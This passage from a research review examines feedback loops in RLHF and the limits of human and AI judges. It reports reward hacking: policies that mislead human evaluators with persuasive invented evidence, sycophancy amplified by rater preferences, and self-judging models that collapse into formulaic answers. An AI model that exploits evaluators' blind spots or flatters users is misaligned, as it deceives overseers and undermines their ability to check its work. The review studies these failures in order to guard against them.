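where $p_0$ is the starting model and $r(x)$ is the reward that people's choices imply. Suppose 1% of pictures are in a style whose reward is 0.5 higher than that of all the others. After 10 rounds, that style makes up about 60% of the output, and after 20 rounds more than 99%.

After $t$ rounds, selection produces exactly what RLHF would produce with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds are equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.1, and every further round weakens the penalty. This happens even if nobody fits a reward model or intends to train on preferences.

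The average reward rises every round until only the outputs with the highest reward remain, even if those are confidently stated errors that people mistook for good answers.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using an image classifier in place of human judges. When the classifier's scores favoured aeroplanes, the model came to generate almost nothing else. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned to an image. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and those classes came to make up a larger share of the generated images.

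Mixing in real data kept the classes roughly balanced while the average reward still rose. With four candidates per choice, the theory guarantees that the model stays close to the real data only if there are more than three real examples for every selected one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data pulled the output back towards the real distribution but did not defend the model against malicious choices.

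### Two models that train on each other's output

With one model and fixed preferences, more selection gives people more of what they choose. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that this can fail when two models learn from each other. Each model trains on a mixture of real data, unselected model-made data and selected model-made data. Some of the model-made data come from the other model, whose users may want something different.

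The researchers first ask when such a pair settles down. Let $s_1$ be the most that the first model's next version can change for each unit of change in the two current models, and $s_2$ the same for the second. Their condition, rewritten in these terms, is that $\kappa$ must be less than 1, where

$$\kappa = \max\left\{\frac{2s_1+s_2}{1-s_1},\;\; \frac{s_1+2s_2}{1-s_2},\;\; s_1+s_2\right\}$$

The three terms cover updating the first model before the second, the second before the first, or both at once. Each round then multiplies the distance from the final state by at most $\kappa$. If both sensitivities are 0.2, $\kappa$ is 0.75, and ten rounds remove at least about 94% of the distance. If both are 0.25 or more, the theorem does not guarantee that the models settle.

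Real data don't change when the models change, so they lower the sensitivities. Zhang and colleagues prove that the pair settles if the share of real data is above some threshold for both models. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model with plenty of real data can still collapse if it also learns from a group of models that train only on one another.

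Zhang and colleagues then ask what happens if developers add more selected data for one model. They define alignment, $J$, as the average reward that the model's own users would give its outputs. If $w$ is the selected share of its training data, the effect on its final alignment is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{1-w}\,\big\langle \nabla J,\; S\,h \big\rangle$$

The vector $h$ is the direction in which the selected data push the model, and $\nabla J$ is the direction that would most improve alignment. The matrix $S$ converts the initial push into the final change, after both models have reacted to each other. The angled brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. Even if $h$ points in broadly the same direction as $\nabla J$, $S$ can turn it so far that $Sh$ does not.

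### How a good push can end badly

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a text model that captions images and an image model that draws from captions, each with two features. The human push improves the feature that users care about, but the formula gives a final state in which it is worse. However, their coupling matrix, which describes how a change in one model returns after passing through the other, has an eigenvalue of about -1.64, so each trip through the loop multiplies a deviation along one direction by 1.64 and reverses its sign. Repeated training would move away from the final state instead of reaching it, and the example does not meet the condition their theorem requires.

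The same reversal can happen in a loop that does settle. As an illustration, suppose the two features of a caption are its accuracy and its level of detail, and that users care only about accuracy. People select captions that are slightly more accurate but much less detailed, a push of $(1, -2)$. Sparse captions lead the image model to draw vaguer and less accurate pictures, which in turn make the next captions worse. Let every entry of the coupling matrix be 0.4, so that a change in either feature comes back as 0.4 times that change in both. The captions, measured from where they started, then follow

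$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}\theta + w\begin{pmatrix}1\\-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0, so the loop settles. The table gives the results as multiples of the selection weight $w$.

| Trips through the loop | Accuracy | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | -2.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | -2.40 |
| 4 | 0.02 | -2.98 |
| 5 | -0.18 | -3.18 |
| 10 | -0.73 | -3.73 |
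| Final state | -1.00 | -4.00 |

With the image model, accuracy ends at -1 instead of staying at +1, and doubling the selection weight doubles the damage. The captions are still more accurate than at the start for the first four trips through the loop, so someone running a short experiment would conclude that selection helps.

This loop settles even though it fails the condition on $\kappa$, which is sufficient for settling but not necessary. In linear systems of this kind, the condition allows at most one sixteenth of a change to return after a full trip around the loop. With feedback that weak, selection can backfire only if it pushes almost at right angles to what users want (more than 86 degrees away, compared with 63 in the illustration). Such reversals are therefore mainly a risk in loops more tightly coupled than those the theorem covers.

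### Experiments with two models

Zhang and colleagues ran three experiments, all with formulas in place of human selectors.

The first was a simulation with 24 features and an adjustable coupling strength. At first, the selected data always pushed both models in a helpful direction. With weak coupling, more selection for the first model improved both models' final alignment. With strong coupling, it still helped the first model but harmed the second. This supports the theory in a system that settles, though here the selection harmed the other model's users.

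The second used two image generators trained on CIFAR-10. One had simulated users who preferred warm colours (the warm model), and the other had simulated users who preferred cool colours (the cool model). At first, half of each model's training data were real and half selected. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images to the warm model's 8,000 training images per round, raising its selected share to 60%. The addition improved the warm model's final score when at most 30% of its model-made data came from the cool model, but lowered the score in a setting where more did. When both models took most of their data from each other, both scored poorly and the addition made little difference.

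The score was probably lower because some of the added images came from a model with the opposite preference, so the push itself pointed less towards warm colours. This explanation is simpler than the one in the caption example. A developer could check for this cause by recording where selected data come from and whose preferences they reflect.

The images also show reward hacking. As training continued, many became blurred patches of nearly uniform colour, with the original object unrecognisable. The simulated users gave these images high scores because the formula rewarded saturated colour in the preferred range, so higher "alignment" in this experiment did not mean better pictures.

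The third experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. One copy summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Each model's score barely changed on its own task but rose on the kind of text the other handled. Testing a model only on its intended task could therefore miss the influence of another model's data.

The theory also assumes that each model's training has a single best solution, which is generally untrue of large neural networks. Estimating $S$ for a large model is difficult, so developers cannot yet use the formula to predict whether more selection will help. Zhang and colleagues describe their experiments as stress tests and proofs that the effect can exist, and do not estimate how often it occurs in practice.

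### When people's preferences change too

So far, people's preferences have stayed fixed while the models changed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let both change. A vector $w_t$ describes which features people like in round $t$, and after each round it moves towards the average features of the model's output, $\bar\varphi$:

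$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

If $\beta$ is 0.1, preferences move a tenth of the way towards what people have just seen. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.)

When the model trains only on selected output, any kind of item can take over if it starts far enough ahead in both the model's output and people's preferences. Once it has taken over, people's preferences match it, but they would be equally satisfied if another kind had won, so asking them whether they like the output would not reveal that anything had gone wrong.

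With enough outside reference data, however, the loop has only one final state, whatever the starting preferences. The proof requires so much reference data that selected data can make up at most a sixth of the total, even if people choose almost at random. If people pick the best possible item over the worst one 88% of the time, this limit falls below 0.3%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that these are worst-case figures.

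The experiments suggest that much less reference data can be enough. They trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds, again using a formula in place of users. When the generator trained only on selected images, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% if the users initially preferred aeroplanes, and cats came to dominate if they preferred cats. With 90% reference data, all ten classes stayed near their original shares in both cases.

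Choosing the reference data carefully reduced the amount needed. The researchers wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. A balanced reference set that made up half the training data missed this target for all four. A set weighted towards those classes met it while making up a third of the training data, and cost about a third less than a balanced set large enough to work.

These experiments provide little evidence about changing preferences, though. In the main runs $\beta$ was 0.01, so preferences could move at most 18% of the way towards the model's output in 20 rounds. The simulated users also started out preferring the class that won. A model with fixed preferences would have collapsed in much the same way, as Ferbach and colleagues had already shown.

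### From recycled data to recycled ratings

The result for selection by a single, fixed group of people applies most directly to ratings, because Ferbach and colleagues' formula is the same as the one for RLHF. The result applies equally to a fixed AI judge.

The thresholds for real data do not apply to human ratings in the same way. Real data gives the model examples of good output, and a constant supply limits how far it can drift. Mixing human ratings with AI ratings only changes the average preference. Suppose an AI judge picks the more confident of two equally good answers 70% of the time, while people pick each equally often. A reward model trained on 80% AI labels and 20% human labels would learn to prefer the confident answer 66% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, this reduces the confident answer's undeserved advantage from 0.85 to 0.66 in log-odds. Under repeated selection with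 no real data, confident answers would still take over, but after about 28% more rounds. None of these theorems gives a minimum share of human ratings that would prevent this.

In model collapse, models trained on recycled data lose information by accident, whereas training on ratings actively moves a policy towards the judge's errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies this in a loop that retrains the reward model on the current policy's answers. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed and ignores how the policy's answers will change it. The paper shows that the policy can then exploit a weak spot in the reward model, and that retraining on the resulting answers can reinforce the error.

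In their simulations, this happened even though the reward model learned from correct scores. It was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, which more human labels would not fix. Real iterated RLHF does not always fail this way, and in Wolf and colleagues' experiments fresh labels reduced over-optimisation. Gauthier and colleagues propose penalising the policy for answers that would shift the next reward model in its favour. This prevented the collapse in tests that included a 1-billion-parameter language model.

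The theory of changing preferences may best fit a judge that learns from the policy it rates. Wei and colleagues' equation describes people who come to like what they see, but it could also describe an AI judge whose standards move towards the policy's output after each update. In that case, whichever of the policy's habits started with a large enough advantage could become permanent, and the judge would approve of it. Nobody has yet tested the equation on an AI judge.

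## How human judgement itself fails as a check

Most remedies for reward hacking eventually rely on human judgement. But people make mistakes too, and a policy can learn to exploit them as it does an AI judge's. People can favour answers that are wrong but persuasive, or that flatter them. On some questions they have no settled opinion, or disagree with one another for good reasons. If they see an AI system's verdict before giving their own, their labels may repeat the mistakes they were supposed to catch. Even so, people can expose some tricks that AI judges miss, because their mistakes are different enough.

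### Wrong answers that persuade people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how well people could judge a language model's answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of close reading had three minutes to judge each answer. Other people, working in groups with no time limit, had already determined the correct answers. In the second task, the model wrote programs, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. An average of 34 tests per problem determined whether a program was correct.

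The researchers trained the reading policy once with a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments and once with a reward model fitted to general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded the programming policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because the evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Source of the training reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
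|---|---|---|
| Reading: verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained policies' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were barely more accurate. Random guessing would give a 50% error rate on the reading questions, so the evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than chance. The trained policies backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the policy's wrong answers misled people far less often.

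The reading result now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw no passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding convincing. With the full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. With the same model and shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. Chandna and colleagues therefore concluded that reward hacking had disappeared in that run too, which is true only if reward hacking is defined as requiring a fall in accuracy.

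The critics re-examined only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, the code had also cut off about a third of the problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team, who said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a person with no time to check a long text.

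The evaluators did have the passage, so the invented evidence fooled them. The reading experiment is still good evidence of what happens when a reward cannot depend on the facts, but it does not show that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

Models can also persuade people without being specially trained to do so. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had language models argue for assigned answers to hard two-choice questions in conversations of up to five minutes. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later accepted advice 67% of the time from a model that had always been right and 21% of the time from one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which model to trust. Arguing for the truth gave a model an advantage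 only when people already felt very confident in their own answer.

People who label answers for training rarely find out whether they were right, much like the group without feedback. However, they usually read a finished answer instead of talking to the model, and Jones and colleagues found that simply stating an answer was much less persuasive than a conversation.

Research does not necessarily correct a mistaken first impression. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) showed people long answers by GPT-4, told them it was usually but not always right, and let them check its claims online. Participants became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

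### Answers that please people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

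The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This early assessment did not include an experiment testing the changes separately, so it is unclear how much the user ratings contributed.

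User opinion misled OpenAI a second time when it reviewed the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the trial more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, take testers' impressions more seriously and let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company had also promised to change its training methods.

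The users and the testers were all people, but they judged different things. A user who pressed thumbs-up may simply have enjoyed the answer, while the testers checked whether the model behaved as the company intended.

An experiment supports the idea that people reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, both when they considered hypothetical situations and when they talked to a model themselves. They also trusted the sycophantic model more.

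Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Suppose a share $p$ of the starting policy's answers agree with a user's mistaken belief, and the reward model scores them $\Delta$ higher than otherwise equal answers that disagree. Under the KL-penalised objective, the best policy agrees in a share of its answers equal to

$$\frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}+1-p}$$

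If raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, $\Delta$ is 0.2. If $p$ is 30% and $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy ends up agreeing in 76% of its answers. Hiring more raters would not remove this bias, so it is an important exception to Lambert's rule that human preference data has little bias.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues with a similar conclusion. In that analysis, training increases agreement if, among the answers the starting policy writes, the agreeable ones tend to receive higher rewards. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could also push many raters' choices in the same direction, but have not yet tested this.

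### Preferences that people do not hold firmly

Labels can also be unreliable because raters have no strong view. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. People failed to report 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

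This effect, called choice blindness, suggests that people do not hold many of these preferences firmly and that their written explanations are poor evidence of why they chose an answer. It does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the participants had already made their choices and ordinary labelling software does not swap them. The explanation page also showed only one answer, which made a swap harder to notice than if both answers had been side by side.

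AI judges had a related weakness. Wu falsely told 15 language models that they had preferred an answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected when their earlier reasoning was still visible. When only their choice was visible, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. When Wu reported a model's choice correctly but pressed it to change that choice, the typical model did so 91% of the time.

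In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on preference labels, some of which had been reversed at random. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers for an 86-million-parameter model. The same drop required reversing 33% for a 2-billion-parameter model. Yet with 10% of labels reversed, accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

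A developer who checks only accuracy will probably not notice when reversed labels weaken the policy's incentive to improve. Suppose raters prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time. Reversing 16.3% of the labels reduces this to about 70%, so the better answer still wins. In the Bradley-Terry model, however, the difference in reward between the answers falls from 1.39 to 0.86, which gives the policy less incentive to improve if the KL penalty stays the same.

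Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Real raters are presumably also least certain about close pairs. Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N selection. With half the labels reversed, selection did no better than choosing at random, even though the selected answers' proxy scores kept rising. The gold reward came from a reward model trained on the original labels, so no human judged the answers in this test.

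Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that before combining raters' labels, developers should check whether the raters have stable opinions, for example by repeating a question later or rewording it. In two existing datasets, leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators at random would also change some close verdicts, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency was biased in a particular direction. They accept that preferences are probably real when one answer is clearly better, and are more concerned about questions of value.

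### Experts who disagree

Hiring experts removes some mistakes but does not guarantee that they will agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies by language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists trained together on the scoring rubric for 90 minutes, then each scored eight aspects of every reply from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

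The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Reliability on the eight aspects ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 and was lowest for how well a reply made clear the limits of what an AI system can do. Raters disagreed more on replies about suicide and self-harm than on those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

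Much of the disagreement came from consistent differences in standards. On the lowest-scoring aspect, one psychiatrist gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI system and not a professional, and so gave 92% of replies a 2. Another thought it was enough for a reply to recommend professional help and not claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a reply a 4, the first nearly always gave it a 2.

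The average of those scores, 3, represents neither psychiatrist's opinion. Training on the average could also teach a policy to add the same reminder to every reply, which would raise its score from the strict psychiatrist without improving the advice. Collecting more ratings would not settle which standard is right, so the developer has to choose one.

Three raters are too few to show how much psychiatrists disagree in general. The intraclass correlation also tends to be low when most replies are of similar quality, even if the raters' scores are fairly close. Still, the gap between the two standards is clear from the scores themselves.

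### Human labels that copy the AI's answer

A person's label can also reflect an AI system's opinion instead of their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators worked on subjective labelling tasks, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made them more confident but not faster, and moved the overall mix of labels towards the model's.

The researchers then used the labels to measure the models' accuracy. Some models scored as much as 0.56 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the assisted labels than with labels from people who had seen no suggestions. So a developer who used the assisted labels as the gold reward could easily miss reward hacking.

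Many evaluation tools show a person the AI judge's score and ask for corrections, which can bias the person towards that score. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on evaluation methods, cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment before making their own tended to agree with it even when it was wrong. Developers often give the corrected scores back to the judge as examples, which will reinforce the judge's mistakes if people have approved them.

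Annotators may also use a chatbot without telling anyone. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) describes the wide availability of language models as a new challenge for studies that collect written answers. Chatbot use may be even harder to detect in preference labelling, where an annotator only has to click on one of two answers.

### Where people catch what AI judges miss

People can be useful without being more accurate than an AI judge, provided they make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 416 people and 3,957 items, which included false claims, deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. Three people voted on each item, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered it separately. Reference answers determined who was right. The results per 1,000 items were as follows.

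| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 498 | 127 |
| People wrong | 155 | 220 |

Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% for people and 65.3% for Sonnet, but people were right on 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. A better measure is the correlation between errors, which was 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. By the formula Kohli used, a group of people and a model together count as about 1.42 independent votes, and the two models together count as 1.25.

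When people and Sonnet disagree, it is hard to know which to believe. If exactly one side was right, it was Sonnet 55% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried rules that chose between the human and AI answers according to how confident each side was. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human or AI answer, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the more accurate side alone. The researchers had picked tasks that were difficult for AI models, which left people more errors to correct.

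Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had more success with fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* used 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, with careful human ratings as the gold standard. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of ordinary raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

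Training a policy against the checker could undermine this method, because the policy would learn to write answers that the checker confidently approves. People would then never see the most successful tricks unless they also reviewed a random sample of answers.

Neither experiment used answers from a policy trained to exploit the AI judge. Where policies had learned to exploit the judge, people rejected the wordy dialogue in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment and spotted the invented rules in Liu and colleagues'. They only had to read the answers and think about what the user wanted. Wen and colleagues' evaluators failed at a different kind of task, which required comparing an argument with a long passage or thinking of a test that would break a program. Human review is therefore more likely to catch padding, irrelevance and strange refusals than false details that take work to check.

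### What improves human labels

The most obvious improvement is to give people enough time. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a question about a passage that would take most people well over ten minutes to read, and the evaluators were wrong on more than 40% of questions even before the model was trained with RLHF. The researchers did not vary the time limit, so they could not measure the effect of a longer one. Using several raters also reduces careless mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, about five points less than the majority vote.

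Developers also need to check whether their annotators are paying attention. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $41 to $93. The same number cost $69 with local students, who were also more accurate than the crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English.

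AI assistance can help or mislead human raters, depending on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues gave raters different kinds of assistance with sentences that were difficult for the checker. Showing the checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence made people rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped them when the checker was right without misleading them when it was wrong, and raised the combined accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. This benefit disappeared as the raters gained practice, so a developer would have to keep testing whether the assistance helped.

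Shi and colleagues found worse results when the assistance suggested answers. People who saw three possible answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong by itself, compared with 36.7% for people without help. When Gemini instead divided the task into steps and filled in many of the answers, the corresponding figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall human accuracy still rose by two percentage points, because people agreed with Gemini more often when it was right. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the assistance had helped, even though people were catching fewer of the AI's errors. The researchers caution that their comparison does not prove the assistance caused these changes.

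One safeguard is to have people judge each case before they see the AI's verdict. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels text in several languages, does this and then has an expert review the disagreements. The model sometimes flagged examples that the annotators had missed, so its verdicts were still useful in the review.

However, grading blind leaves people to do difficult work alone. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* points out that people find it hard to turn a long answer and a complicated rubric into one number, and that they often change their standards as they read more answers. The essay recommends having experts decide which facts a good answer must contain, then using a language model to look for them. Because the experts decide before the policy answers, its answer cannot influence their judgement, but the model can still make mistakes when matching the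 facts.

People may also judge better if they see the case against an answer. Recchia and colleagues had some participants read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when GPT-4's own answer was wrong but did not improve their accuracy overall. The section "Checks other than fresh human ratings" covers debate, which builds on this idea.

Finally, Jones and colleagues' results suggest that developers should tell raters about their mistakes. Developers could mix in some questions with known answers and reveal those answers afterwards. This would help raters learn when to distrust a model, and would show developers how often raters accept a convincing wrong answer.

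## Checks other than fresh human ratings: known answers, human-written references and debate

To be useful, a check on an AI judge needs information that the policy's answers cannot influence, such as known answers or verified references, but it doesn't need a fresh human opinion. In one experiment, showing the judge the known answer to 1% of the problems was nearly enough to prevent reward hacking. Debate trains a second player to attack the policy's answers, but provides no outside information. In a large experiment, it reduced reward hacking only after the researchers limited how much the second player could write.

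### A model that marks its own answers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on school maths problems. The model wrote a solution to each problem. The same model, with its current weights, then read the problem, the solution and the final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes", so a probability of 90% gave a reward of -0.11 and 50% gave -0.69.

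Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Over six runs, it stayed close to that of a model trained on the known answers. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge worked about as well. Zhou's similarly sized self-judging model made no such progress on school maths, but it had to answer with its reasoning switched off. Rentschler and Roberts' model could write out full solutions, and may mainly have been learning to use an ability it already had.

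The researchers then kept training well past the point where accuracy levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, with the final answer repeated or the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given.

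Averaging four judges' scores did not prevent the collapse. The judges were the model itself and frozen models from three other developers. The average was less erratic than a single judge's score, but the policy still found phrases that most of the judges scored highly.

### One known answer in a hundred

For some of the problems, the researchers next put the correct answer into the judge's prompt. The policy never saw these answers, so it could not tell which problems had them. When 10% of problems had a known answer, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. With 1%, or 100 answers in a set of 10,000 problems, accuracy fell slightly but did not collapse.

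Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples anchor the judge's notion of correctness. The size of the rewards offers a more specific explanation, although they did not test it. Suppose that, late in training, the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 99% for one wrong solution and 95% for another. The two rewards differ by 0.04. On a problem where the judge can see the true answer, it might give a right solution 99% and a wrong one 1%. Those rewards differ by 4.6, about 110 times as much, so one such problem can affect training as much as a hundred others.

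If this explanation is right, the 1% figure depends on the reward formula. If the reward were the plain probability, the ratio in this example would be about 25. Ordinary group-relative policy optimisation would remove most of the advantage, because it divides each difference by the spread of scores in its group, a step that Rentschler and Roberts left out.

What a model learns from the anchored problems must also carry over to the rest, and Google DeepMind's debate experiment, described below, suggests that it might. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team trained a policy on known answers, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller when an AI judge supplied the reward. They suggest that a trick for fooling a judge works on many questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each one. If so, the effect of penalising the trick might carry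 over just as easily.

Anchors probably need to be included from early in training. The algorithm learns by comparing six solutions to the same problem, and if all six are wrong, they get similarly low scores when checked against the known answer, so the policy learns very little.

### Tasks without known answers

Rentschler and Roberts also tried reading comprehension, with 1,600 questions from eight datasets. They rewarded one policy only for matching the known answers. A second policy's reward also depended on whether a judge thought the passage supported the answer. The test used passages that contradict common knowledge, where the model should answer from the passage. The starting model scored 28.2%, the policy trained on known answers alone 61.8%, and the policy with both rewards 70.4%. On new questions from the training datasets, however, the policy with both rewards scored 57.0%,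 compared with 62.1% for the policy trained on known answers alone.

The judge's opinion therefore added something the answer key lacked. But every training question had a known answer, so the experiment does not show that having known answers for only a few questions would be enough outside maths.

For essays, the nearest equivalent would be to have people judge a random 1%, with the policy unable to tell which ones. This would cost much more than in maths, where one known answer can be used to check any number of solutions to the same problem. Each essay judged needs its own verdict, so a training run that produced 500,000 essays would need 5,000 new verdicts. The policy might also learn to fool the human judges, as the previous section described.

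An answer key can also miss bad reasoning, because it checks only the final answer. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave the policy the true answer with each maths question during training, then a random wrong answer during testing. Policies rewarded for matching the key, or by a judge that checked only whether the answer was correct, learned to write reasoning that led to whatever answer they were given. When the judge instead checked whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, the policy mostly ignored the planted answers and got over 80% of the problems right.

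### References written or verified by people

Many questions have a correct answer that is too long or too varied for a program to match. An expert can write a reference answer in advance, and an AI judge can then compare responses with it. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much this helps.

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, with full answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. GPT-4 had written that benchmark's reference answers, and the researchers corrected 15 of the 40 that were wrong or badly reasoned. Six language models then answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the answers.

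The table shows how well two AI judges agreed with the experts when choosing the correct answer from a pair, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement).

| Judge | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
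| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a human-written reference, the judges were reliable mainly on questions they could already answer. When a judge couldn't answer a question, giving it its own answer as the reference lowered its agreement with the experts. Zhou's method of making the judge answer first had the same limit on difficult coding problems. A small judge with a human-written reference could do better than GPT-4o without one.

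The researchers also tested whether it mattered who wrote the reference. They used the questions that experts said GPT-4o had answered correctly, and averaged the results for five judges. Agreement was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers, a difference within the margin of error. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had altered to be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that correctness matters more than human authorship. People still had to check which of the model's answers were correct, but this may take much less than an hour per answer.

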